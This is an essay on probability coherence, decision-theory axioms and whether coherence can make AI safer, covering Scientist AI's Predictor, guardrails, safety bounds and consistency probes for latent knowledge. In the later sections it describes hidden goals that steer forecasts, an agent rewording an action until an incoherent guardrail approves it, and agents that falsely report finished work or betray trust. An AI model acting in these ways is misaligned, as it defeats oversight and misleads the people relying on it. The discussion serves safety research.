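This pulls every answer towards one half, more strongly when N is small. Suppose a large sample would give 0.05 for "bank teller" and 0.04 for "feminist bank teller", and β is 1. Checking two facts about each imagined Linda takes longer than checking one, so a person might imagine ten cases for "bank teller" and only two for "feminist bank teller". The average judgement is then 0.125 for "bank teller" and 0.27 for "feminist bank teller", which is the conjunction fallacy.

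*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) offers a rival account, which attributes the conjunction fallacy to noise in memory that sometimes turns a remembered "yes" into a "no" or the reverse. With a suitable error rate, the two accounts make the same average predictions for single events and conjunctions. The noise account also explains why most conjunctions don't produce the fallacy, which is most common when one part is much more probable than the other.

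Zhu and colleagues argue that the correction gives up coherence for accuracy. This is right, and it is consistent with the accuracy theorem, on which any incoherent set of answers is always less accurate than some coherent set. Changing the coconut answers from 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 to 7/9, 5/9 and 2/9 makes them coherent and lowers the total squared error by about 0.04 whatever happens to the coconut. But finding those numbers requires having all three answers at once, and someone who answers one question at a time never does. A computer can store its answers and correct them together, so this excuse for incoherence is weaker for a machine than for a person.

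Language models seem to have a similar problem. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) studies their incoherence and discusses both accounts of human judgement. Filbry and colleagues found that models contradict themselves far less when they can see their earlier answers, which also fits the sampling account.

Some psychologists have argued that people can judge accurately without being coherent, so studying incoherence tells us little about how well they do. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* (Zhu, Newall and colleagues, 2022) tested this on poker novices, occasional players and experts. More coherent judgements tended to be more accurate, both across the groups and across individuals. This research gives no reason to let a machine commit the conjunction fallacy when it can compare both answers.

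### Allais's choices

The case against the independence axiom is much stronger. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that can be presented as lotteries in which one of 100 numbered tickets is drawn. The table lists the prizes.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
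| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain. They also prefer D to C, because both will probably pay nothing and D has the larger prize. But A and B pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. On the other eleven tickets, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D.

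No assignment of utilities fits the common pattern of preferring A to B and D to C. If winning nothing has utility 0, preferring A to B means that 0.11 times the utility of $1 million exceeds 0.10 times the utility of $5 million. Preferring D to C means the opposite.

Leonard Savage made these choices when he first saw the problem, though his own axioms rule out the pattern. After rearranging the prizes by ticket number, he decided he had made a mistake and switched to C. But when Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky showed people written arguments for and against the axiom in 1974, most of those who had violated it continued to do so.

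The philosopher Lara Buchak defends them in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She argues that a rational agent may care about how a gamble's outcomes are spread as well as their average. In her theory, the agent values a gamble by starting with the worst outcome's utility and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. Expected-utility theory is the special case where r(p) = p. A cautious agent might use r(p) = p², so a half chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of its value.

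Suppose this agent gives nothing utility 0, $1 million utility 1 and $5 million utility 2. Option A is worth 1. Option B is worth about 0.990, which is 0.99² × 1 for the chance of at least $1 million plus 0.10² × 1 for the chance of the further $4 million. Option C is worth 0.11² × 1, or about 0.012, and option D is worth 0.10² × 2, or 0.020. The agent therefore uses the same rule to choose A over B and D over C.

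One reply is the money pump for independence, which an agent can escape by committing to a plan. Another reply concerns agents that gamble often. If the cautious agent values money in proportion to its amount, a coin toss that wins $2.50 or loses $1 is worth −1 + 0.25 × 3.50 = −0.125 to it, so it refuses. If the agent is offered 100 such tosses one after another and judges each alone, it refuses them all. Yet together they would win $75 on average, with less than one chance in 10,000 of an overall loss, and the agent would value the package at about $65.

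Buchak's agent can avoid this waste by judging its bets together, if it knows that more are coming. A trading program that makes thousands of small bets will then behave almost as expected-utility theory recommends. But a person choosing once whether to have a dangerous operation has no similar gambles to average over. A medical adviser with the independence axiom built in would treat a patient's dislike of a wide spread of outcomes as an error, even though the patient may have thought about it carefully.

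### Ellsberg's urn and ranges of probability

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice in which, unlike in Allais's lottery, some of the odds are unknown. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people prefer a bet that pays $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red to one that pays $100 if it is black. They also prefer a bet that pays $100 if the ball is black or yellow to one that pays $100 if it is red or yellow.

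An agent with a single credence in each colour can't have both preferences. Preferring the bet on red means its credence in black is below 1/3, while preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" means it is above 1/3. The pattern violates Savage's version of independence, since yellow pays the same on both bets in each pair.

The usual defence is that a single probability misrepresents what people know about the urn. Between 0 and 60 of the balls could be black, so the agent might hold a set of probability distributions in which the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for a rule called maxmin expected utility, which ranks bets by their lowest expected utility over the set.

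| The bet pays $100 on | Lowest expected payoff | Highest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| Black | $0 | $66.67 |
| Red or yellow | $33.33 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $66.67 | $66.67 |

The rule produces both of the common preferences. Tests found that current reasoning models also favour known odds, as people do. Whether this counts as a defect depends on whether this defence succeeds.

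Some judgements are incoherent even when probabilities are ranges rather than single numbers. Tversky and Kahneman point out that the conjunction rule also applies to upper and lower probabilities. If an agent uses a set of probability distributions and each one obeys the axioms, none of them makes "feminist bank teller" more probable than "bank teller". An engineer could therefore hard-code the axioms for each distribution without requiring the agent to settle on one.

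The main objection to ranges is dilation, where evidence makes a credence less precise. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin and draws a ball from another urn, which holds black and yellow balls in a wholly unknown proportion. The agent's credence in heads is exactly 0.5, and its credence in black ranges from 0 to 1. The friend looks at both results and reports only that they "match", meaning heads with black or tails with yellow. If b is the probability of black, the probability of heads given a match is

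0.5b / (0.5b + 0.5(1 − b)) = b.

The agent's credence in heads now ranges from 0 to 1 as well. If the friend had reported "no match", its credence in heads would have been 1 − b, which has the same range. An agent with a single credence of 0.5 in black would have kept its credence in heads at 0.5.

Dilation can make an agent lose money. Before the report, a maxmin agent will pay $49 for a ticket that pays $100 on heads. After either report, the ticket's lowest expected payoff is $0, so the agent will sell it for $1 and lose $48 for certain. If the agent foresees this, it will pay to avoid hearing the report.

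Defenders answer that the report does tie the coin to an urn the agent knows nothing about. That justifies the wide credence but doesn't justify selling the ticket. An agent that trades only when it expects to gain under every distribution in its set would also buy the ticket for $49, but would then keep it. The loss therefore comes from combining credence ranges with the maxmin rule. A designer who wants a system to represent ignorance has to choose its trading rule as carefully as its credences.

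### Possibilities nobody listed

Even a set of distributions covers only the events it lists. Suppose a diagnostic system assigns three diseases credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Since these add up to 1, the system is certain that the patient has one of the three. If the patient has an unidentified disease instead, no symptom can lead the system to suspect it, because Bayes' rule only shifts credence among the three listed diseases.

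The problem comes from applying the axiom that certain truths have credence 1 to a list that isn't really complete. The obvious repair is to add an entry for "something else" with a credence of 0.1 and reduce the others to 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18. The system is then coherent again and no longer overconfident. But updating requires the probability of the evidence if the answer is "something else", and nobody can say what that probability is.

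Suppose the patient develops a rash that each of the three diseases causes in 1% of cases. If "something else" would also cause it in 1% of cases, the credence in "something else" stays at 0.1. If an unknown disease would cause it half the time, the credence rises to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.009), or about 0.85. The system's conclusion depends almost entirely on a guess about how often an unknown disease would cause the rash.

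In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for revising credences after someone identifies a new possibility. The agent gives the new possibility some credence and keeps the ratios between its old credences, as in the reduction to 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18. This works when the new possibility has no bearing on how the old ones compare. It fails if the agent rated influenza above a cold because of a high temperature and then realises, for the first time, that the thermometer may be faulty. That doubt weakens the case for influenza more than the case for a cold, so the ratio should change.

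The probability axioms allow all of these revisions, since they govern only the credences held at one time. The danger comes from fixing the list of events permanently and letting credences change only by Bayes' rule. A system needs some way to change the list and to detect when evidence is improbable given every entry.

### The preface paradox

A fixed list of axioms can also conflict with reasonable judgement when an agent has to accept or reject statements outright. In 1965 the logician David Makinson described an author who believes every statement in a book but apologises in the preface for the errors that must remain. The author has checked every statement, and also has good reason to think that a long book contains a mistake.

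Suppose the book makes 300 statements, the author has credence 0.99 in each, and errors occur independently. The probability that all 300 are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, so the author should be about 95% confident that at least one is false. These credences obey the probability axioms. But if the author believes all 300 statements and also believes that at least one is false, the 301 beliefs can't all be true, which violates logical consistency.

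The author defends the inconsistency on the grounds that every way of removing it looks worse. Deleting the apology would be arrogant, and deleting statements would discard well-supported claims without finding the error. Requiring more than 99% confidence before believing anything doesn't solve the problem, because it recurs in a longer book.

Some philosophers reply that the author considers each statement highly probable but doesn't fully believe it. That removes the contradiction, though by this standard people believe very little. Others accept that the author believes each statement but reject the rule that anyone who believes A and believes B should believe "A and B", so the author can believe each statement without believing that all of them are true.

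Similarly, a database that treats every record as true and rejects anything inconsistent with the rest must reject an accurate audit which finds that some record is wrong. Storing a credence with each record lets the database keep both the records and the audit. Enforcing strict consistency on outright beliefs is therefore riskier than enforcing the probability axioms on credences.

### When sources contradict each other

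The author's beliefs conflict only when taken all together, but information from several sources often contains direct contradictions. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every conclusion, so a system that reasons classically has to keep contradictions out or prevent them from affecting unrelated conclusions.

The largest attempt to deal with this by hand is Cyc, a store of common-sense knowledge that computer scientist Douglas Lenat began building in 1984. Its builders gave up trying to keep the whole store consistent and divided it into contexts, which they call microtheories. For example, Dracula is a vampire in the context of Bram Stoker's novel, but vampires don't exist in the context of everyday life. Cyc answers each question within a particular context, which also draws on more general ones, and the builders require consistency only among the statements in those contexts.

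Putting statements in separate contexts works well in fiction, law and history, where each statement clearly belongs to one context. It helps less when two sources describe the same thing for the same purpose. Suppose an allergy test indicates that a patient is allergic to penicillin, but the patient remembers taking it without trouble. Putting the two reports in separate contexts doesn't settle whether the doctor should prescribe penicillin.

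In 1977 Nuel Belnap designed a paraconsistent logic for a computer that takes information from several sources. It marks each statement as "told true", "told false", both or neither. If one source reports that a patient is allergic to penicillin and another reports that she isn't, the logic marks the statement "both", and nothing follows about her blood type. But a useful inference is lost. From "the rash came from penicillin or from soap" and "it didn't come from penicillin", people conclude that it came from soap. This inference isn't generally valid in Belnap's logic, because the proof that a contradiction implies everything uses the same step.

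Belief revision removes the contradiction instead. In a theory that Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and Makinson published in 1985, an agent that accepts new information gives up old beliefs that conflict with it, while keeping as many as it can. Logic alone doesn't determine which beliefs to give up, so the designer also has to rank them by how reluctant the agent should be to lose them, for example by putting a laboratory test above a patient's memory.

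An agent with credences can often avoid the contradiction, because "the test was positive" and "the patient remembers no reaction" are both true. Suppose 10% of such patients are allergic, the test is right 95% of the time and memory 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The odds of an allergy are then 1/9 × 19 × 1/4, or a probability of about 0.35. A cautious doctor would choose another drug. This approach keeps classical logic and the probability axioms, but requires an estimate of each source's reliability.

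A designer could also make the agent reject any report that fits badly with what it already believes, which could screen out some false reports but also delay the correction of the agent's mistakes. Trpin and Justin's *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry* gives an example where such resistance served scientists well. In 2011 an experiment appeared to show neutrinos travelling faster than light. Physicists doubted the result because it clashed with relativity, and the cause turned out to be a badly connected cable. But physicists also took decades to correct Robert Millikan's 1913 value for the charge of the electron, because they discounted better measurements that disagreed with his.

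Trpin and Justin simulated agents that know which events in a small world influence one another but have to estimate the probabilities. Some agents accepted all evidence, and others rejected any that would make their beliefs less coherent. "Coherent" here means that the beliefs support one another, which is more than the axioms require. For example, if a restaurant is crowded half the time, noisy half the time, and both 45% of the time, one of the paper's coherence measures divides 0.45 by 0.5 × 0.5 to get 1.8. A value of 1 would mean that crowding and noise are unconnected.

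Rejecting ill-fitting evidence made the agents more accurate when much of the evidence was wrong at random, but less accurate when little of it was wrong or when the errors were biased in one direction. The probability axioms never require an agent to discard evidence, so a system can obey them without copying the physicists' deference to Millikan.

### Three people and one score

Conflicts between people's preferences are harder to treat as errors in a report. Developers commonly train AI systems on comparisons in which people pick the better of two answers. They then fit a score to each answer so that

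P(A preferred to B) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B)).

According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), the most common model of human choice in AI alignment allows for random mistakes but not for circular preferences.

Suppose three people compare a brief answer, a thorough one and a witty one. Ana ranks them brief, thorough, witty. Ben ranks them thorough, witty, brief, and Chloe ranks them witty, brief, thorough. A majority of two to one prefers brief to thorough, thorough to witty, and witty to brief. These majority preferences form a circle, like the company board's votes, so no set of scores can reproduce them.

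The model's best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts a 50-50 split in each comparison, although the real split is 67-33 every time. Each of these people has a firm, transitive ranking, and the preferences become circular only when the rankings are combined. But a developer who looked only at the scores would conclude that these people don't care which answer they get.

Fitting separate scores for Ana, Ben and Chloe represents each person's ranking correctly, but the system still has to choose an answer. If it gives three points for first place, two for second and one for third, every answer gets six points. Ranking the answers by these totals satisfies transitivity, but that doesn't settle how to be fair to all three people, because the system can still pick any answer. Adding up the points also assumes that the gap between Ana's first and second choices matters as much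 as Ben's, which can't be determined from their rankings.

### The case against expected utility as a standard for AI

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that a single score can misrepresent even one person's preferences. Their example is someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may be unable to rank the two options or call them equally good. A utility function must still contain an exact exchange rate between freedom and security. An AI system that acts on that function may steer people towards one kind of life before they have formed a preference.

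Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that maximising expected utility is often computationally impossible. For instance, a planner might prefer road networks that allow a short round trip through every town. Checking whether such a trip exists is an NP-complete problem, so the planner can't always work out which network it prefers. They cite a 2022 result by Modibo Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no efficient method makes choices that both maximise utility and satisfy the axioms. An agent with such a utility function must either make approximate choices that break the axioms or obey the axioms and do worse by its original goals.

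Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that expected-utility theory doesn't explain the reasons behind preferences. It can show someone how to trade equality against efficiency once they have decided what each is worth, but not how to decide that. They therefore propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate these standards. The system could still have a complete ranking within one task, because people are usually willing to weigh their aims against one another when the task is narrow.

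This resembles Cyc's solution, with preferences in place of facts. *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, a forum post that its author labels low-confidence speculation, makes the related claim that human values are influences on choice that vary with the context, and that no single fixed utility function describes them. One commenter replied that people can still remove the conflicts they care about without adopting a utility function for everything. That seems right. A parent who is strict at work and lenient at home isn't being exploited, but would have reason to change if the two habits kept undoing each other.

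### A coherent model of incoherent people

Defenders of the axioms have a good reply to much of this, which is that an agent can obey the axioms while modelling people who don't. It can be 85% confident that a student will rate "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller", while giving "feminist bank teller" the lower probability itself. It can also attribute different rankings to Ana, Ben and Chloe without having a circular ranking itself.

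An assistant can make Allais's choices for a client without violating independence if it values doing as the client wishes. It then assigns high utility both to "the client wanted A and got A" and to "the client wanted D and got D". But this defence makes the axiom very easy to satisfy, just as almost any behaviour maximises some utility function if outcomes are described finely enough. Independence then constrains the assistant's attitude to following instructions, but not its choices about the client's money.

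The reply is convincing for credences. The Bayesian program for recommending flights went wrong with real people because it assumed that they always choose according to their preferences. A better model of how people choose would fix this, and it can be just as coherent.

Such an account has to make assumptions about human error, however. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that one can't tell from choices alone whether someone is pursuing a goal or wants the opposite and reliably gets it wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite this argument and suggest assuming that people make reasonable use of limited time and memory, so that a decision after long thought is better evidence of what they want than a hurried one. Researchers can build this assumption into a Bayesian model as a prior, so the proposal keeps the probability axioms even though its advocates reject expected utility.

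The reply is weaker for completeness, because an assistant has to act on its model of the person. Suppose it helps the person choosing between freedom and security, and represents their uncertainty as a tie. If moving abroad then becomes $10 cheaper, the assistant will favour moving, even though $10 wouldn't decide it for the person. The assistant could avoid this by giving the highest utility to asking the person. That works for the decision to emigrate, but not for the hundreds of small choices that lead up to it, such as which country's job adverts to show first. An assistant whose own preferences were incomplete could order the adverts at random, and a saving of $10 wouldn't change that.

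## Could built-in coherence make AI safer?

A system that only estimates probabilities doesn't need preferences, so its designers can avoid the disputes over the independence and completeness axioms. Scientist AI, the most detailed proposal for making AI safer through coherence, describes such a system, which would answer questions honestly and block dangerous actions by other AI systems. The argument for its safety depends on untested assumptions. More modestly, coherence makes an agent harder to exploit and lets people detect some errors in answers they can't check directly.

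### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI because they think ordinary training can give AI systems goals that nobody chose. A model that learns to imitate human writing may also learn to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation. A model that learns from people's approval may learn to influence people instead of informing them. Scientist AI would learn only to explain its data, and would use those explanations to estimate how likely any statement is to be true. Scientists could use it to choose between hypotheses, and developers could use it to check what AI agents are about to do.

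*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the mathematics of the system's main component, the Predictor. The Predictor takes a question and some background information and returns a probability.

Their design begins by separating what people claim from what is true. A language model that trains on a false sentence becomes more likely to repeat it. The Predictor's training data would instead record who wrote the sentence, where and when. For example, the Flat Earth Society's website claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The data would contain only the true statement that the website made this claim in 2025. Only direct measurements, computation results and proven statements would enter the data as plain facts.

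The Predictor then has to explain why people make the claims they do. Suppose three newspapers report that a bridge has closed. If it has, that explains all three reports, but if it is open, each report needs its own explanation, unless the newspapers copied one another. The training procedure always includes a claim's truth among the possible explanations for why someone made it. The Predictor therefore learns to estimate the probability that the bridge has closed, as well as the probability that a newspaper would report it. A user can ask whether the bridge has closed and get the first estimate instead of an imitation of a journalist.

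Bengio and colleagues specify what the labelling of sources must achieve, but don't yet have a finished method for doing it. Mistakes could be serious, because the Predictor treats everything with a "fact" label as certain. If a false claim got that label, no later evidence could lower the Predictor's confidence in it.

### One correct answer to every question

The training objective is a score that reaches zero only when every answer matches the Bayesian posterior. Coherence alone couldn't determine the answers, because countless sets of answers are coherent. The posterior also depends on how well each theory fits the data and on a prior that favours short theories. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior probability, so a theory ten bits longer starts out 1,024 times less probable.

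Coherence is therefore a training target here rather than a hard constraint, and Bengio and colleagues accept that the Predictor will never represent a perfectly consistent distribution. The Predictor can answer a question in one pass through the network, which is fast but may be incoherent. Alternatively, a second component, the Explainer, can generate unobserved statements relevant to the question, and the Predictor can average its answer over the cases where they are true or false.

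Suppose the question is whether a mathematical conjecture is true, and the Explainer proposes a proof sketch. The Predictor gives a probability of 0.7 that the sketch works, which would make the conjecture true. If the sketch fails, it gives the conjecture a probability of 0.4. The averaged answer is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82. If the direct answer was 0.6, training penalises the conflict between the two. Some current models persistently fail this kind of test, and Potash warns that a system built on their judgements would inherit errors that averaging can't remove.

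In 2025 Bengio and colleagues argued that having a single best answer matters for safety as well as accuracy. If two answers scored equally well, the choice between them would have to depend on something other than the evidence, possibly a hidden goal. For example, a system with the hidden goal of making a bank fail could give the more alarming of two equally good forecasts and start a run on the bank. If only one answer gets the best score, any other answer scores worse, so training works against the hidden goal.

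This argument fails when a question includes a contradictory condition. Suppose someone asks how likely a bank is to collapse, given that its main branch is both open and closed at noon. The condition has probability zero, and so does the condition together with the collapse. The ratio rule then gives 0/0, and every answer satisfies the training objective, much as every conclusion follows from a contradiction in classical logic. An agent with a hidden goal could therefore give whichever answer serves that goal.

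Bengio and colleagues therefore want the system to reject contradictory questions. Contradictions are easy to detect in the bank example, but not in general. For example, it can be very hard to check a question's assumption that some seating plan works for the 100 wedding guests. Training may also do little to correct answers that depend on very improbable conditions. If a condition has a probability of one in a billion, even a large error in the answer barely changes the probability of the condition and the event together.

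A single best answer also helps only if training gets close to it. With limited computing power, training stops early, and many patterns of error produce the same imperfect score. A hidden goal could still affect which errors the Predictor makes.

### The guardrail

Developers could use the Predictor as a guardrail that checks each output before release. The Predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm with and without the output's release. The system withholds the output if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold. Suppose the harm has a probability of 0.1% without the output and 0.2% with it. The log-odds rise by about 0.69, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the output. A rise from one in a million to two in a million also increases the log-odds by about 0.69, so the guardrail is strict about rare disasters. The comparison relies on withholding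 being the cautious choice, which it may not be if a doctor needs the answer in an emergency.

Averaging over theories makes the guardrail more cautious when the science is uncertain. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, and an action has a 40% chance of causing harm under one and no chance under the other. A system that settled on the harmless theory would approve the action, but the guardrail would estimate the risk at 20%. The 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues treats vague safety rules similarly. The guardrail considers several plausible readings of a rule and rejects an action that is too likely to break at least one of them.

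The guardrail must also distinguish what would happen if it released an answer from what usually happens when such answers appear. The models that Potash tested nearly always got a similar distinction right. In one exception, DeepSeek V4-Pro estimated a 67% chance that a battery would keep its capacity if technicians charged it slowly. That was the success rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly, mostly on the production line where slow charging worked best. The correct answer for a battery picked at random was 60.5%. The model's answers to the component questions implied an average of 60.5%, so comparing that figure with its direct answer would have exposed the mistake.

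### What the safety bound proves

Training could produce a dangerous Predictor before it gets close to the posterior, and the main theorem of the 2026 paper limits the probability of this. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit. At every stage of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

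Before training, Predictors have random weights. If these untrained Predictors are grouped by approximate score, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument's strength depends on whether C and R are small. The theorem requires only that C be finite. If C × R is greater than 1, the bound is true but useless.

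Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot could seriously harm 100 users only if its guardrail misjudged 100 messages to each of them. If one Predictor in 100 makes any particular misjudgement, and the misjudgements are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. They offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. The errors might not be independent, since a single fault, such as treating flattery as harmless, could cause all 10,000. They also acknowledge that dangerous Predictors might not be rare if the training score is insensitive to the errors that matter.

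They expect C to be small because training never rewards a Predictor for its effects on the world. Developers are not allowed to choose between versions based on what happened after release, since that could favour a version that makes its own forecasts come true. They may only add such outcomes to the data for a later training run. Training could still favour dangerous Predictors by accident if they shared some feature that improves the score.

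Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Researchers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar scores, but failing to find them wouldn't prove it. Sampling random networks is unlikely to settle the question either, because random networks almost never score as well as trained ones.

The wider safety argument also requires the Bayesian posterior itself to be safe behind the guardrail. Many outputs that each carry a little risk could together carry a large one. If each of 1,000 outputs raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01, and the increases were additive, the odds would rise by a factor of about 22,000. A developer would need to limit the total risk as well as the risk from each output.

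Bengio and colleagues say their argument doesn't cover misuse of an honest Predictor, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, hostile inputs, or agents that developers build around the Predictor. They also measure safety by the posterior's estimates of harm, so the argument offers no protection against a hazard that the posterior underestimates. The theorem identifies what developers would have to establish about a real system, but nobody has yet done so.

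### Predictions that change what they predict

Even a perfect Predictor can face a question with several correct answers if people act on what it tells them. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too. If the system announces 10%, they hold back and the chance becomes 10%. If it announces 90%, they invest heavily and the chance becomes 90%. An answer of 80% would also be correct, but unstable. The probability axioms allow all three answers, so a system with a hidden goal could choose among them without being incoherent or inaccurate.

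The 2025 proposal recommends avoiding the choice by asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer. Heitzig objects that this describes the wrong world, because the founder and her investors will see the answer. The 2026 version of Scientist AI instead treats the announcement as an action and predicts its effects. The program around the Predictor then looks for an announcement that would remain correct after people reacted to it. If it finds several, it chooses among them by explicit rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted harm. If it finds none, it can pick the announcement that comes closest to remaining correct.

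The ban on rewarding consequences also limits this kind of steering, but doesn't exclude all of it. Bengio and colleagues describe a marker that moves one step left or right along a line. Its chance of moving right equals whatever probability the Predictor announces, provided that is between 25% and 75%, so every announcement in that range is accurate. A Predictor that fully met their formal condition would have to treat left and right symmetrically. It could still keep pulling the marker towards the centre, but not towards a point five steps to the right of it.

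Heitzig proposes removing the choice by having the system report a set of probabilities instead of a single probability. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if readers acted on all or any part of it. Several sets may qualify, but a theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees that one of them lies inside all the others. The system always reports that smallest set.

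Suppose the startup has a 30% chance of success if the system declines to answer. If the system announced 30%, investors would be disappointed and the chance would fall to 20%. Announcing 20% would lower it further, and so on down to 10%, where the forecast would match the actual chance. If answers must be ranges, and higher forecasts never lower the chance of success, Heitzig's rule gives "10% to 30%". If the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, the rule gives a single probability.

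The range of 10% to 30% leaves out 90%, although announcing 90% would make it come true. A variant of the rule includes every individual probability that would come true if announced, but in this example it gives 10% to 90%, which is too wide to be of much use to the founder. The rule also relies on the system's estimates of how people would react to each answer, so an error or bias in those estimates would still affect the result. Checking the estimates is also harder, because ordinary scoring rules reward honest single probabilities and, as Heitzig notes, don't extend easily to sets.

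### Protection against exploitation

Coherence could also protect agents that trade or negotiate with other agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes negotiations in which one agent finds and exploits a flaw in another, which is easiest when the exploiter is the more capable agent. The flaw could be of any kind, but incoherence is especially convenient to exploit because it guarantees a profit without any knowledge of the outside world.

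*Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) reports that ChatGPT was open to Dutch books because it didn't recognise when two sentences had the same meaning. The paper also points out that an exploiter can take advantage of even a tiny doubt about a logical truth by promising a large enough prize. An agent that gives "it will rain or it won't" a probability of 0.999 would bet $1 to win $2,000 if the statement is false, which can never happen.

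A small flaw can cause a large loss if the exploiter can raise the stakes or repeat the trade. Filbry and colleagues point out that multiplying every stake in a Dutch book by the same number multiplies the profit by that number. Limits on spending reduce this risk but don't remove it. Under the formula of Reason and colleagues, an agent whose credence shifts predictably by 0.1 can lose 9% of its wealth per round, which would leave it with only 39% after ten rounds.

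The more serious safety risk is that an agent could exploit an incoherent guardrail. Suppose a guardrail blocks actions with an estimated risk above 10%, and it estimates the risk of one action at 20% when the action is described in plain language but 2% when it is described in technical language. An agent could get the action approved by trying different wordings until one passes. A guardrail that gave the same estimate for every wording of an action would prevent this, but it would still approve the action if that estimate were 2%.

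Coherence doesn't protect an agent from lies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also describes agents that claim to have finished work they haven't done, or that build up trust and betray it when the stakes are highest. An agent with perfectly coherent credences can still lose everything by trusting a false report from such a partner, so its developers would still need ways to verify what other agents tell it.

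### Checking answers that nobody can verify

People who don't know the right answer to a question can still notice when two of a machine's answers conflict. Suppose someone turns a chessboard round and swaps the colours of all the pieces and the side to move. A chess program's estimate of the chance that the player to move will win should stay the same, even if no human can tell who is ahead. Potash credits Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr with using logical consistency in 2023 to evaluate models on tasks without known answers. Paleka and others then turned the idea into the betting tests for forecasters.

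A large gap between a model's direct and averaged answers suggests an error, but a small gap doesn't guarantee accuracy, because comparing the answers can't reveal a mistake that affects both equally. In Potash's test, the two answers differed by at most 0.1 in log-odds, yet the models' direct answers missed the truth by 0.21 to 0.41 on average, or about 5 to 10 percentage points near a probability of 50%. Some of that error came from the difficulty of turning words such as "usually" into numbers.

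The checks may also become less informative if developers train models to pass them, because a model could learn to avoid only the contradictions that the checks cover. Dragonevskiy predicts that training on small groups of related statements will carry over to new examples of the same patterns, but not to contradictions that appear only in larger groups. If that is right, developers could train on the small groups and keep the larger ones for testing.

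### Consistent features that aren't knowledge

Researchers have also tried to use consistency to find out what a model knows when its answers may be dishonest or mistaken. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a method called contrast-consistent search. It turns each question into a pair of texts, one with the answer "yes" and the other with the answer "no", and records the model's internal activations for each. It then trains a small probe to convert the activations into two probabilities, p and q, that minimise

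(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)².

The first term penalises pairs that don't sum to 1. The second term penalises uncertainty, because otherwise the probe could output 0.5 for everything. The method doesn't need to be given correct answers, and it leaves the model unchanged. The rationale is that truth is consistent across negations and that few other features inside a model are likely to be.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that this reasoning fails, because any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the formula. Suppose a probe gives "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0 when a question mentions a river, and does the reverse when it doesn't. Every pair sums to 1 and no pair is uncertain, so the penalty is zero, even though the probabilities don't depend on which answer is true. In experiments, Farquhar and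 colleagues also found cases where such methods detected another prominent feature instead of knowledge.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) presents a method for removing such distractions before training the probe. The original method already subtracts the average difference between "yes" texts and "no" texts, since that difference is prominent but uninformative. Cluster-norm first sorts the activations into groups and makes this adjustment within each group. If river questions formed one group and all other questions another, the adjustment could hide the difference between them. Cluster-norm is less likely to help with a feature such as the opinions of a character the model is imitating, because those opinions can be as consistent as the truth. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to persist in future methods that don't use correct answers.

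Scientist AI imposes many constraints besides consistency across negations. Its estimate that a bridge has closed has to fit measurements, paraphrases, logical consequences and reports from many sources, and a feature that only detects rivers would fail almost at once. It is much harder to tell the truth apart from what a well-informed person would say, because the two agree nearly everywhere that people can check. They differ where people are wrong, which is where an honest Predictor would be most useful.

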